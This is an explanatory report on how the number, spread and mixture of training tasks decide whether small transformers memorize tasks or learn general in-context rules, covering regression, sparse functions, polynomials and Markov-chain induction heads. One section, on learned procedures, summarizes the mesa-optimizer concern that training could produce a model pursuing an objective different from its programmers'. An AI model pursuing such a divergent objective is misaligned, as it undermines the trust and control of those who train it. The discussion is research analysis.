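# How the number of training tasks changes what transformers learn from Markov chains, modular arithmetic and function classes

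## Tasks, memorized tasks and general rules

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. Since 2022, researchers have trained small transformers on artificial problems that come in many versions, such as sequences from different random processes or sums with different hidden coefficients. They vary how many versions the training data contains. A network trained on few versions tends to memorize each one, while a network trained on many can learn a general rule that also works on versions it wasn't trained on. Researchers are trying to find out where this change happens, what the network computes on either side of it, and why a network that has learned a general rule sometimes loses it with further training.

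A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, predicts the next token. In a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words, while in these experiments they may be numbers, states or points. The transformer represents each position as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes how much every earlier position should count and adds a mix of their contents in those proportions. Feedforward blocks then transform each position's list separately. During training, an algorithm measures the error of the predictions (the loss) and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. The weights stay fixed after training.

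A network with fixed weights can still adapt to its input. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the language model GPT-3 a few dozen worked examples of a task such as unscrambling words, followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern. They called this in-context learning, where the context is whatever comes before the prediction. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from scratch or recognized tasks from its training, and suspected that the answer varied by task. Using a made-up word after one definition looks like learning from scratch, but translation can't be learned that way because a handful of examples doesn't contain a whole language.

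In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate recognizing a task from learning it from the examples. They tested GPT-3 and other models of that time by changing the labels in the examples. With random labels, a model can still identify the kind of task (such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative) but can't learn which label goes with which input. Accuracy under random labels beat chance and barely changed with model size. When the team replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a model had to learn the pairing from the examples, accuracy rose with model size and with the number of examples. They acknowledged that a large model might still be mapping the symbols back to concepts from its training. Nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized body of text, so it's hard to be sure that any task is new. In a small artificial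 setting, the experimenter chooses the training tasks and so knows which tasks are new.

### New examples and new tasks

In this report, a task is one fixed rule that generates examples. The task count, K, is the number of distinct tasks in the training set.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest tasks possible. Each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. Before training, the experimenters fill K urns at random. To make each training sequence, they draw balls from one urn, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The network predicts the next colour without a label identifying the urn.

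There are two ways to test such a network on new sequences. The first test uses fresh draws from one of the K training urns, so the task is familiar even though the exact sequence probably did not appear in training. The second uses draws from a newly filled urn, which is a new task. Papers often call these tests in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but "training tasks" and "unseen tasks" are plainer names. A network can perform perfectly on the first test and be useless on the second.

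Suppose a model is trained on two urns, A with 30% red balls and B with 80%. It could use retrieval, scoring each stored urn by how well it fits the draws so far and then averaging the urns' predictions in proportion to their scores. It could instead use inference from context, estimating the mix from the draws alone. If every mix is equally likely beforehand, the correct estimate of the chance of drawing red is the number of reds plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two.

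If ten draws from urn A include four reds, retrieval puts 97% of its weight on urn A and gives red a probability of 0.31, close to the true 0.30. Inference from context gives 5/12, or 0.42, which is clearly worse. If five of ten draws are red from an unseen urn that is half red, inference from context gives 0.50 and retrieval gives 0.40. After a hundred draws with fifty reds, retrieval puts almost all its weight on urn A and gives 0.30, so the extra draws have made its estimate worse.

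Both strategies use the context without changing the weights, so both count as in-context learning. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found the difference between them in trained networks. The researchers made each task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by applying a different random linear map to the pixels and shuffling the ten labels differently. A transformer received a sequence of labelled images from one task and classified the next image. The researchers measured how much accuracy rose between the first prediction in a sequence and the last.

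With few training tasks, accuracy didn't rise along the sequence, because the network had memorized the tasks and needed no examples. With more tasks, accuracy rose only on training tasks, because the network used the examples to identify which familiar scramble it faced. Accuracy on unseen scrambles rose only when the network was large and had trained on at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks. Such networks, trained only on digits, reached 62% accuracy on pictures of clothing after 99 examples, compared with 74% on digits. Rising accuracy across the context is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a general rule if the experimenters tested it only on training tasks.

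### A prior over stored tasks

Retrieval and inference from context are the same calculation with different starting assumptions. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, and updating it with the evidence gives a posterior. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to language models. Its example is a prompt with the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". The two statements raise the probability of one concept from training, the short biography in which a nationality follows a name, and this concept makes "Polish" the likely next word.

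For a set of K tasks the calculation is

p(next token | context) = Σₖ p(task k | context) × p(next token | task k, context)

where the sum runs over the tasks. A prior that spreads its weight over the K training tasks, and gives zero to everything else, makes this formula retrieval. A task that starts at zero stays at zero however long the context grows, which is why a hundred draws couldn't rescue the prediction for the half-red urn. A continuous prior over the whole family, such as every possible mix of balls, replaces the sum with an integral and makes it inference from context. Wurgaft and colleagues compared transformers with both formulas on urns, linear regression and a classification problem. In all three, the outputs moved between the two formulas as the task count and the length of training changed.

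A formula used this way is a reference predictor. Researchers compute its outputs on the same sequences and measure how far the network's outputs are from them. For Markov chains, where a task is a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, each strategy has two versions that use different statistics of the sequence, so there are four reference predictors. A close match describes what a network computes but not how it computes it. The word "retrieval" can mislead because it suggests that the network first picks a task and then solves it. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) points out that the Bayesian sum has no separate recognition step, since the same weighted average both recognizes the task and solves it.

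Training favours retrieval because the training distribution contains only K tasks. A network with unlimited data and computing power would reproduce that distribution, since nothing else reaches a lower loss. By that standard, a network that handles unseen tasks has fitted its training data imperfectly. Surprisingly, among the endless ways to fit data imperfectly, networks often learn a solution that captures the whole family of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity.

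### The linear-regression precedent

The experiment that established these ideas for later work used linear regression. In Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a task is a vector w of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. An example is a random input x with the target y = w·x plus noise, and the network receives up to sixteen examples of one task. Both reference predictors have exact formulas. For K stored vectors, the best estimate of w is an average of them weighted in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is a vector's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. For the Gaussian prior over all vectors, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a term that shrinks the estimate toward zero. Its formula is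 ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs, y holds the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

An eight-layer network matched the finite-prior formula up to about 64 training tasks, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its outputs drifted toward ridge regression. Some drift is expected, because a finite prior with enough vectors resembles the Gaussian, but the network approached ridge regression much faster than the finite-prior formula did. It also beat a version of the formula that blurred each stored vector by the amount that worked best on new tasks, so storing blurred copies of the training tasks doesn't explain the result.

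To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues held the number of tasks, K, fixed and trained on more sequences per task. Below a certain K, the extra training moved the network's outputs toward the finite-prior formula. Above it, they moved toward ridge regression, even though the finite-prior formula has the lowest possible training loss at every K. The threshold was between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks for the eight-layer network and near 2^11.5 (about 2,900) for a smaller four-layer one. Extending the small network's training from 500,000 steps to 2 million did not change its threshold.

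The task-count threshold depends on the network, the data set and the length of training. In a larger, twelve-layer network, it rose from roughly 2^14 to 2^15 to 2^16 as the dimension of the problem rose from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and making the small network deeper or wider raised it. In the simplified model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), with ten-dimensional inputs, training on 10 tasks produces memorization-like behaviour and training on 100 is enough for generalization.

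The length of training matters because a network can learn a general solution and then lose it. Below its threshold, the small regression network first approached ridge regression and then turned back toward its memorized tasks. Over most of that range, the step at which it turned back grew roughly as the square root of K. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and, for task counts between 2^7 and 2^11, saw networks reach full performance on unseen tasks and then lose some of it, a pattern called transient generalization. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above the threshold, but their runs were finite and can't rule out a later one. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives such a reversal above the threshold in a solvable model of documents with hidden topics. The general solution appears first and lasts longer when task diversity is greater, but the specialized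 solution eventually replaces it. If transformers behave the same way, some networks may look permanently general only because training stopped before the reversal.

### Learned procedures and learned optimizers

Some of the interest in this shift comes from AI safety, where one worry is that training could produce a network that runs its own optimization process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer, found by an outer optimizer such as the training algorithm. Its objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. The paper argues that diverse environments favour mesa-optimizers.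 If N situations each need their own policy, training has to divide its effort among all N, while a model that works out its policy on the spot can put all its effort into the current situation. Training a transformer on more tasks applies a similar pressure.

A network that runs a learning procedure differs from one that looks up answers, but the general rule it follows need not be a search over an objective. For example, adding one to a count of red balls and dividing is a learning procedure that involves no search. Ridge regression can be computed with a single matrix formula or with many small steps that reduce an error. The two methods can give identical outputs, although only the stepwise one resembles a search. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so a bottle cap, in their example, is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle. *From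 Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses "mesa-optimization" more loosely, for the in-context learning algorithm in general. On the stricter definition, good accuracy on unseen tasks rules out pure lookup but does not establish whether the network is a mesa-optimizer.

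## Sparse linear functions, decision trees and sparse polynomials

Few function classes have an exact reference predictor like the one for linear regression, because the Bayesian average usually takes too much computation. Researchers instead compare the trained network with ordinary learning algorithms. If the network matches a good algorithm on new functions, it has learned something general, although exactly what it has learned is harder to identify than in linear regression.

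### Learning from fresh functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the experimental setup that later work followed. Each sequence pairs inputs, each a list of 20 random numbers, with the outputs of one hidden function. A 12-layer transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. Besides ordinary linear functions, they trained networks on three harder classes.

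A sparse linear function is a weighted sum w·x in which only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. The positions of those three weights are random, and their values come from a Gaussian distribution. Ordinary least squares does not use the sparsity and needs 20 examples to determine the 20 weights. Lasso adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so it can find a sparse solution from fewer examples.

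A depth-4 decision tree sends an input through four yes-or-no tests. Each test checks whether one coordinate is positive, and the result determines which test comes next. The tests lead to 16 leaves, each with its own random output value. Greedy tree learning builds a tree from examples one split at a time, choosing the split that helps most at each step. Boosting adds up the outputs of many trees, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. The team used XGBoost, a popular boosting program.

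The third class consists of small neural networks with 100 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the units' values. The comparison method trained a network of the same shape from scratch on the examples in the context.

The errors below use a scale on which always guessing zero scores 1.

| Function class | Examples in context | Transformer | Other methods |
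|---|---|---|---|
| 3-sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
| 3-sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Depth-4 tree | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy 0.80, XGBoost 0.62 |
| Depth-4 tree, other methods given only signs | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy 0.50, XGBoost 0.31 |
| Two-layer network | 100 | 0.17 | Trained network 0.17 |

The transformer beat the other two methods by a wide margin on decision trees, but the comparison was uneven. The trees depend only on the sign of each coordinate, and XGBoost's error halved when the team supplied the signs. The transformer had also trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, while the other methods had no such training. It had in effect learned a prior over trees, which is impressive but gave it a large advantage.

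The transformer trained on two-layer networks also handled linear functions, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples. These functions belong to its training class, since two hidden units with opposite weights can add up to a linear function, but a random draw would almost never produce one. The transformer's error fell about as fast as that of a small network trained on the examples, and much more slowly than that of least squares, which is exact once it has 20 examples.

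In all these experiments, every training sequence had a newly drawn function. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, which makes 32 million functions in total. Garg and colleagues limited the number of distinct functions only for ordinary linear functions. With 1,000 weight vectors, the network already did some useful in-context learning, and with 10,000 its error came close to that of the unrestricted network. The network's error fell below 0.001 after 40 examples, which is too low to be explained by looking up the nearest stored vector. The best match among 10,000 vectors would give an error of about 0.5, and the best among 32 million about 0.2.

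The figure of 10,000 can't be assumed to hold for the harder classes, because they differ too much. There are only 1,140 ways to choose 3 positions out of 20, so 32 million sparse functions cover each choice about 28,000 times. The new sparse functions in the test therefore had new weights in familiar positions, and a network could in principle have stored all 1,140 patterns. A depth-4 tree has 15 internal nodes, each testing one of 20 coordinates, so there are about 3 × 10^19 possible arrangements even without counting the leaf values, far too many to store.

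No published experiment seems to vary the number of training tasks for sparse linear functions or decision trees. The existing evidence shows that transformers can learn both classes from a practically unlimited supply of functions, but it doesn't establish a task-count threshold.

### Sparse polynomials with a limited set of features

Panwar and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment, using sparse polynomials. Their inputs have ten coordinates, so there are 55 degree-2 monomials (45 products of two different coordinates, such as x₁x₄, and 10 squares, such as x₃²). A feature set is 10 of these 55 monomials, and a function is a weighted sum of those ten.

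Before training, the researchers chose K feature sets at random. For each training sequence, they picked one of these sets and drew ten new weights, so each function was new even when its feature set had appeared before. A task in this experiment is therefore a feature set. The network received up to 124 examples of each function. The researchers trained networks with K = 10, 20, 40, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, then tested each on functions that used its training feature sets and on functions that used unseen ones. There are about 2.9 × 10^10 possible feature sets (the "3^10" in the paper is a misprint), so even the largest K covered only about one in six million.

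Three algorithms served as baselines:

- Least squares on the true ten monomials uses information that the network doesn't have, so its error is a lower limit.
- Least squares on all 55 monomials works for every feature set but needs 55 examples to determine the weights.
- Lasso on all 55 also works for every set, and it needs fewer examples because it exploits the sparsity.

The researchers also trained a transformer on the full range of feature sets as a substitute for the Bayesian predictor, which required too much computation.

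With small K, networks had low error on their training sets and high error on unseen ones. As K grew, the error on unseen sets fell to the level of least squares on all 55 monomials and eventually approached that of Lasso and the stand-in. The error on training sets rose until, at large K, the two errors were the same.

The rise occurs because a more general network needs more information from the context. A network that has stored ten feature sets needs about 3 bits to identify the right one, while a network with no stored sets needs about 35 bits to identify one of 29 billion. Retrieval from 5,000 stored sets would need only 12 bits, so it would still have a clear advantage on the training sets, but the networks with the largest K did not use retrieval.

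Part of the failure at K = 10 occurs simply because some monomials never appear in training. Ten random sets of ten monomials leave out about seven of the 55 on average. By K = 40 the sets almost certainly cover every monomial, so an unseen set is only a new combination of monomials that appeared in training. Panwar and colleagues describe the improvement as a trend across their seven values of K and don't identify a threshold.

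They repeated the experiment with Fourier series, where the input is a single number and a function is a sum of sine and cosine waves. Each feature set contained 3 of 20 frequencies. From K = 100 on, the errors on training and unseen sets matched and were close to Lasso's. There are again 1,140 possible sets, the same as the number of choices of position in Garg and colleagues' sparse functions, and training on fewer than a tenth of them was enough. The largest run used all 1,140, which left no unseen sets to test. Since these functions are also sparse sums of known features, this is probably the best available hint about sparse linear functions, but it's only a hint because the inputs and features are quite different.

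Theory has begun to cover nonlinear functions with a limited pool of tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) studied functions of the form y = σ(a·x/√d) plus noise, where d is the number of input coordinates. All tasks share the same curve σ, but the direction a differs between them. They compared two simplified single-layer attention models. The kernel learner expands each input into D fixed nonlinear features before the attention step. The feature learner applies attention to the raw input and then fits a curve to the result. They calculated each model's error on training directions and on new ones using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations agreed closely.

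The feature learner usually reached low error with fewer training sequences, but the kernel learner could do better on the training tasks when K was small and training data plentiful. In these calculations, the effect of K depends on its ratio to the number of features, which is d for the feature learner and D for the kernel learner. With 20 inputs and polynomial features of degree one and two, d is 20 and D is 229, so 100 tasks amount to five per feature for the feature learner and about 0.44 per feature for the kernel learner. If full transformers behave similarly, a task-count threshold depends on how a network represents its inputs as well as on the class of functions.

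The kernel learner needs a number of in-context examples that grows as d^k to recover the degree-k part of the curve, while the feature learner can use all parts of the curve once the number of examples is proportional to d.

### Generalizing first and memorizing later

Panwar and colleagues saw transient generalization, which they call forgetting, in their polynomial and Fourier experiments too. They measured it in linear regression, where the effect is cleanest. They trained a network for each K from 2 to 2^20, doubling each time, and the outcomes fell into four ranges:

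| Training tasks | Performance on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never improved |
| 16 to 64 | Improved partly, then fell back to the level of retrieval |
| 128 to 2,048 | Matched ridge regression, then ended between ridge and retrieval |
| 4,096 and above | Matched ridge regression to the end of training |

The paper's main text lists no forgetting between 16 and 64 tasks, but its appendix reports forgetting in that range for every network size tested. Changing the learning rate affected how much a network forgot but did not eliminate forgetting. Forgetting was stronger in higher dimensions, and between 2^8 and 2^11 tasks, bigger networks forgot more. The order is the reverse of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes much later.

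Panwar and colleagues suggest that the network learns a smooth Gaussian distribution first because it is simpler than a list of several hundred arbitrary vectors. A list of two to eight vectors is even simpler than the Gaussian, which would explain why networks trained on so few vectors never generalized.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They replaced the transformer with kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features and can't form new ones. Kernel regression learns the simple polynomial parts of its target, here the retrieval formula, before the complicated parts.

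With little data, the kernel method learns only the average of the training tasks. With more data, it learns terms of degree three, such as yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which multiplies an earlier output by the dot product of its input and the new input. Summing these terms over the context gives a rough regression estimate that requires only the mean and covariance of the training tasks. The method learns higher-degree terms last, and they pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. If this is right, the general solution is an earlier stage of learning the memorized one, and a network loses it by continuing to learn.

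The theory predicts that the last stage depends on the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, meaning how their distribution differs from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon tested this in transformers by removing those statistics while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and the transformers memorized much later. They conclude that what matters is how Gaussian the tasks are rather than how many there are.

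This differs less from the earlier experiments than it seems to, because raising K also makes the set of tasks more Gaussian. It's also unclear how the idea would apply to feature sets or decision trees, where even the complete family of tasks doesn't resemble a Gaussian.

### How widely the tasks are spread

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how much the tasks differ. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the tasks. Each task is a linear function of ten inputs with a weight vector of length one, so it corresponds to a point on a sphere. They trained each network on tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. Every training sequence had a new weight vector, giving over seven million tasks per network, so the networks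 were not short of tasks.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°. An ideal Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior would fail outside the cap.

This is less surprising when less of the sphere is missing. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface, so the network only has to extend its solution to a small remainder. In three dimensions, the same cap covers only 75%, but the transition still occurred near 120°. The transition was also at about the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, found that their task-count threshold changed with both depth and dimension.

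With short contexts, the specialized networks trained on caps below about 90° beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they could rule out most weight vectors in advance.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on combinations of 12 angles and 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048 to see how the number and spread of tasks interact. Networks trained on few tasks failed on every new task, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside it, while those trained on many widely spread tasks handled the whole sphere. The boundary for success at the far pole ran diagonally, so neither the number of tasks nor the angle alone predicts the outcome. Networks trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even on tests near its centre, probably because the training tasks were too thinly scattered.

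The researchers also tried nonlinear tasks, each a two-layer network with three inputs and 12 parameters. When they treated all 12 parameters as one point on a sphere, the transition came at about 60°. When they put each layer's parameters on a separate sphere, it came at about 135°. The class of functions is essentially the same in both cases, so the angle depends on how the researchers parameterize the tasks. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much two of these functions differ, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameter vector but not the function.

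Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, propose a measure based on the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all tasks that can be built by adding and scaling them. They proved that, in the limit of long contexts, a one-layer linear attention model trained on tasks from several separate subspaces can handle any task in their combined span, including mixtures that never occur in training. They also proved that for test tasks tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the error grows as q sin²θ, where q is the dimension of the span. A standard GPT-2-style transformer behaved the same way in their tests.

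The next experiments used polynomials and cosine waves. In one, each training function was a multiple of one of three Hermite polynomials, and the trained transformer could also predict sums of all three. When it was trained on multiples of only one polynomial, it did badly on the others. This fits the monomial experiment, where unseen feature sets recombine familiar monomials once K is large enough to cover them all. But span alone can't explain the 120° transition, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions. Generalization seems to require that new tasks lie within the span of the training tasks, but the training tasks may also need to be well spread within that span.

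### Mixing function classes

Diversity can also mean training on several classes of function at once. Panwar and colleagues trained some transformers on both sparse and ordinary linear functions, and others on decision trees together with either linear functions or small neural networks. Each transformer performed about as well on each class as a transformer trained on that class alone.

In the first attempt, the training data included both ordinary and sparse linear functions, but the network learned least squares and applied it to both classes. Ordinary functions have 20 active weights and sparse ones have 3, so the outputs of ordinary functions vary much more and dominate the training loss. The network learned the sparse class once the researchers rescaled the outputs or drew sparse functions 87% of the time.

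*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing classes can also make training much faster. Training on a single class often begins with a plateau, a long period in which the loss barely falls. A model trained only on sparse linear functions of ten inputs took 33,800 steps to leave the plateau. With one other class in the mixture, it took 17,500 steps on average to leave the plateau on sparse linear functions, with two others 5,300, and with five others 1,900.

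Mixing tasks reduced the number of sparse examples needed by more than it reduced the number of steps, because Kim and colleagues kept the total number of sequences per step constant. Sparse functions made up only a sixth of the data in the mixture of six, so the network left the plateau after about a hundredth as many sparse examples as when it was trained on them alone. The mixture helped even more with parity functions, whose output is the product of a few inputs of ±1. When trained on parity functions alone, the network had failed to learn them in a million steps.

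During the plateau, the network uses the context to identify the function class, then gives the best answer that doesn't depend on the particular function. For linear functions whose weights average μ, for example, it predicts μ·x. At this stage, it can't work out the particular function's weights from the examples.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the classes share some hidden structure that a network learns slowly from one class and faster from several. To test this, they trained a network on one class until it left the plateau and then switched to another, and the second plateau was shorter. They also tested whether the shared structure is an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Training first on a lookup problem that requires this circuit did not significantly shorten the later plateaus, so the shared structure must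 include something else. Mixing in a benchmark of sequences from random automata (simple machines that move between states) shortened the plateaus of the other classes, but the benchmark's own plateau remained.

These experiments used fresh functions throughout, so they test how quickly a network learns a class, not whether it would memorize a limited set of tasks. Kwon and colleagues reproduced part of the effect in their linear attention model. When two groups of tasks share some directions, the shared directions get a stronger training signal, so the model learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. A GPT-2-style network also learned sparse regression before ordinary regression. But the linear attention model predicts that two groups shorten training by at most about 17%, while Kim and colleagues measured 48% for sparse linear functions with a single partner class, so the model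 doesn't explain most of the speed-up.

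## Learning Markov chains in stages when every chain is new

Networks trained on Markov chains also go through long plateaus, even when every training sequence comes from a new chain. These chains are simple enough for researchers to identify what a network computes during the plateau and which circuit ends it. A reduced model explains why the change is abrupt.

### Chains and random transition matrices

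A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current state. For example, the matrix for a chain with two states, A and B, might have the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). From A, this chain stays at A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.3 and stays at B with probability 0.7.

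In the long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state. These shares are its stationary distribution. Moves from A to B must be as frequent as moves from B to A, so 0.1 times A's share equals 0.3 times B's share. The chain therefore spends 75% of its time in A and 25% in B.

Unigram statistics count how often each state occurs, and bigram statistics count how often each state follows a given state. On a long sequence from this chain, a unigram predictor gives A a probability of 0.75 at every step. A bigram predictor gives A a probability of 0.9 after an A and 0.3 after a B, which are the chain's true transition probabilities.

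To make a new task, researchers draw a random matrix, usually one row at a time from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities in a list tend to be nearly equal when the distribution's concentration parameters are high, and a few tend to dominate when the parameters are below one. When every parameter is one, all lists are equally likely, so the probability of staying at A in a two-state chain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

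With this choice, inference from context has a simple formula. If the chain has C states, the sequence so far contains nᵢ moves out of state i, and cᵢⱼ of them went to state j, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + C)

This is the add-one rule for the urns, applied to each row separately. It ignores the small amount of information in the starting state, which hardly matters in a long sequence.

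If every training sequence has its own transition matrix, storing matrices doesn't help a network. This case shows how the network learns to infer a chain from context when it can't rely on retrieval, which needs a limited set of chains.

### The unigram plateau and the drop to bigrams

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. The training sequences were 100 states long and came from Markov chains with two or three states. They drew the rows of each transition matrix from the uniform Dirichlet distribution.

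At first the networks gave every state the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram predictor and improved only slightly for a long time. A second sudden drop took it close to the best achievable loss. Ten networks with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the timing varied.

Two predictors can have the same loss but make different predictions, so the plateau alone doesn't prove that the networks used unigram statistics. The team therefore measured the KL divergence between a network's outputs and those of each reference predictor. During the plateau, the outputs were much closer to the unigram predictor's than to the bigram predictor's. Around the second drop, the divergence from the bigram predictor fell and that from the unigram predictor rose.

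Edelman and colleagues also found stages when the next state depended on the previous two. They trained networks with three attention heads per layer (heads are attention operations that run in parallel) on such sequences. These networks first guessed uniformly, then used unigrams, then bigrams and finally trigrams, which are counts of three states in a row. Networks with one head per layer never did better than the bigram predictor.

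To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning the bigram solution, the researchers trained networks on a range of two-state chain distributions. At one end, the two rows of each matrix were nearly identical, so the current state carried little information and the unigram predictor was close to optimal. At the other end, the two states were nearly interchangeable, so each occurred about half the time and unigram statistics were useless. Every network was tested on the original, uniformly random chains. Networks trained without useful unigram statistics learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though the test chains differed from their training chains.

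Edelman and colleagues suggested that the unigram solution may delay the bigram one. But using symmetric chains to remove the unigram information also made the bigram information stronger, which could account for at least part of the faster learning. If λ is the correlation between neighbouring states in a two-state chain, the average of λ² is 1/6 for uniformly random chains and about 1/3 for the symmetric ones.

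### How a statistical induction head works

The second drop occurs when the two attention layers form a statistical induction head, which averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state. This gives the bigram statistics for that state. An ordinary induction head copies what followed just one earlier occurrence.

Consider the sequence A B A C B A B A, where the network has to predict the ninth state.

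| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | C | B | A | B | A |
| Previous state, added by layer one | – | A | B | A | C | B | A | B |
| Attention from position 8 in layer two | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the first layer, each position attends only to the position before it and copies that position's state into a separate part of its own list of numbers. Position 4, for example, then holds both its own state, C, and the previous state, A.

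In the second layer, position 8 compares its own state, A, with the previous-state entry at every position. The entries match at positions 2, 4 and 7, so position 8 attends equally to those three. The layer then averages their states, which are B, C and B, to give a probability of 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and zero for A. The add-one rule would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The unigram predictor would give A the highest probability because A makes up half the sequence, even though it has never followed another A.

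The order of the layers matters because, before the first layer runs, position 4 contains only a C and no information about the A before it. A single attention layer therefore can't match on that A. In the experiment, one-layer transformers never did noticeably better than the unigram predictor, even with eight times as much training and with feedforward blocks added.

Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers with one head each can compute the bigram statistics this way, with attention becoming perfectly selective as certain weights grow without limit. They also found that by the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous position and the second to the states that had followed earlier copies of the current state.

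In a transformer with feedforward blocks, pair information can take a less direct route to the second layer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, cut the connections inside such a network one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. The matching in the second layer relied mainly on pair information that had passed through the first feedforward block. The network performed the same basic computation as an induction head, which doesn't need this step.

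### Why the drop is sudden

The two halves of the circuit depend on each other, because a record of the previous state is of little use unless the second layer matches states, and the second layer has almost nothing to match without that record.

Edelman and colleagues studied this dependence in a simplified linear model with two states. The first layer has one weight for each distance back in the sequence, and the second has a table of matching strengths between states. Their gradient calculation shows that the first training step already improves the second layer, because the strength of matching a state with itself grows about four times as much as that of matching it with the other state. But in the first layer, the same step gives more weight to the current position than to the previous one. The weight for looking one position back becomes the largest only at the second step, once the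 matching table is partly correct.

The calculation also predicts that the weights for looking back three or five positions will grow along with the weight for looking back one, although only looking back one is useful. In a two-state chain, states that are d steps apart have a correlation of λ^d. Across chains with positive and negative λ, odd distances therefore give a consistent training signal, while the signals from even distances largely cancel. The researchers found this alternating pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. But the linear model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, so it's a poor explanation of how long the plateau lasts.

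Gibson and colleagues derived a reduced model that does have a long plateau. Their chains have ten states, and each training sequence again comes from a new chain. Because the random matrices are drawn with no preference among the ten states, most of a transformer's weights become redundant. The reduced model is a weighted mixture of four predictions: the current state itself, the first layer's average of the states, the second layer's average of the states, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages.

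At the start of training, both layers spread their attention evenly over the sequence, which amounts to counting states. The last three predictions therefore all equal the unigram frequencies. Training quickly removes the first prediction, which just repeats the current state, so the network reaches the unigram solution with little training.

What happens next depends largely on two numbers. The first, δ, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position. The second, β, measures how strongly the second layer favours positions whose first-layer record matches the current state. Both are zero on the plateau. The complete induction head requires both to be very large and the output to come entirely from the second layer's average of the states.

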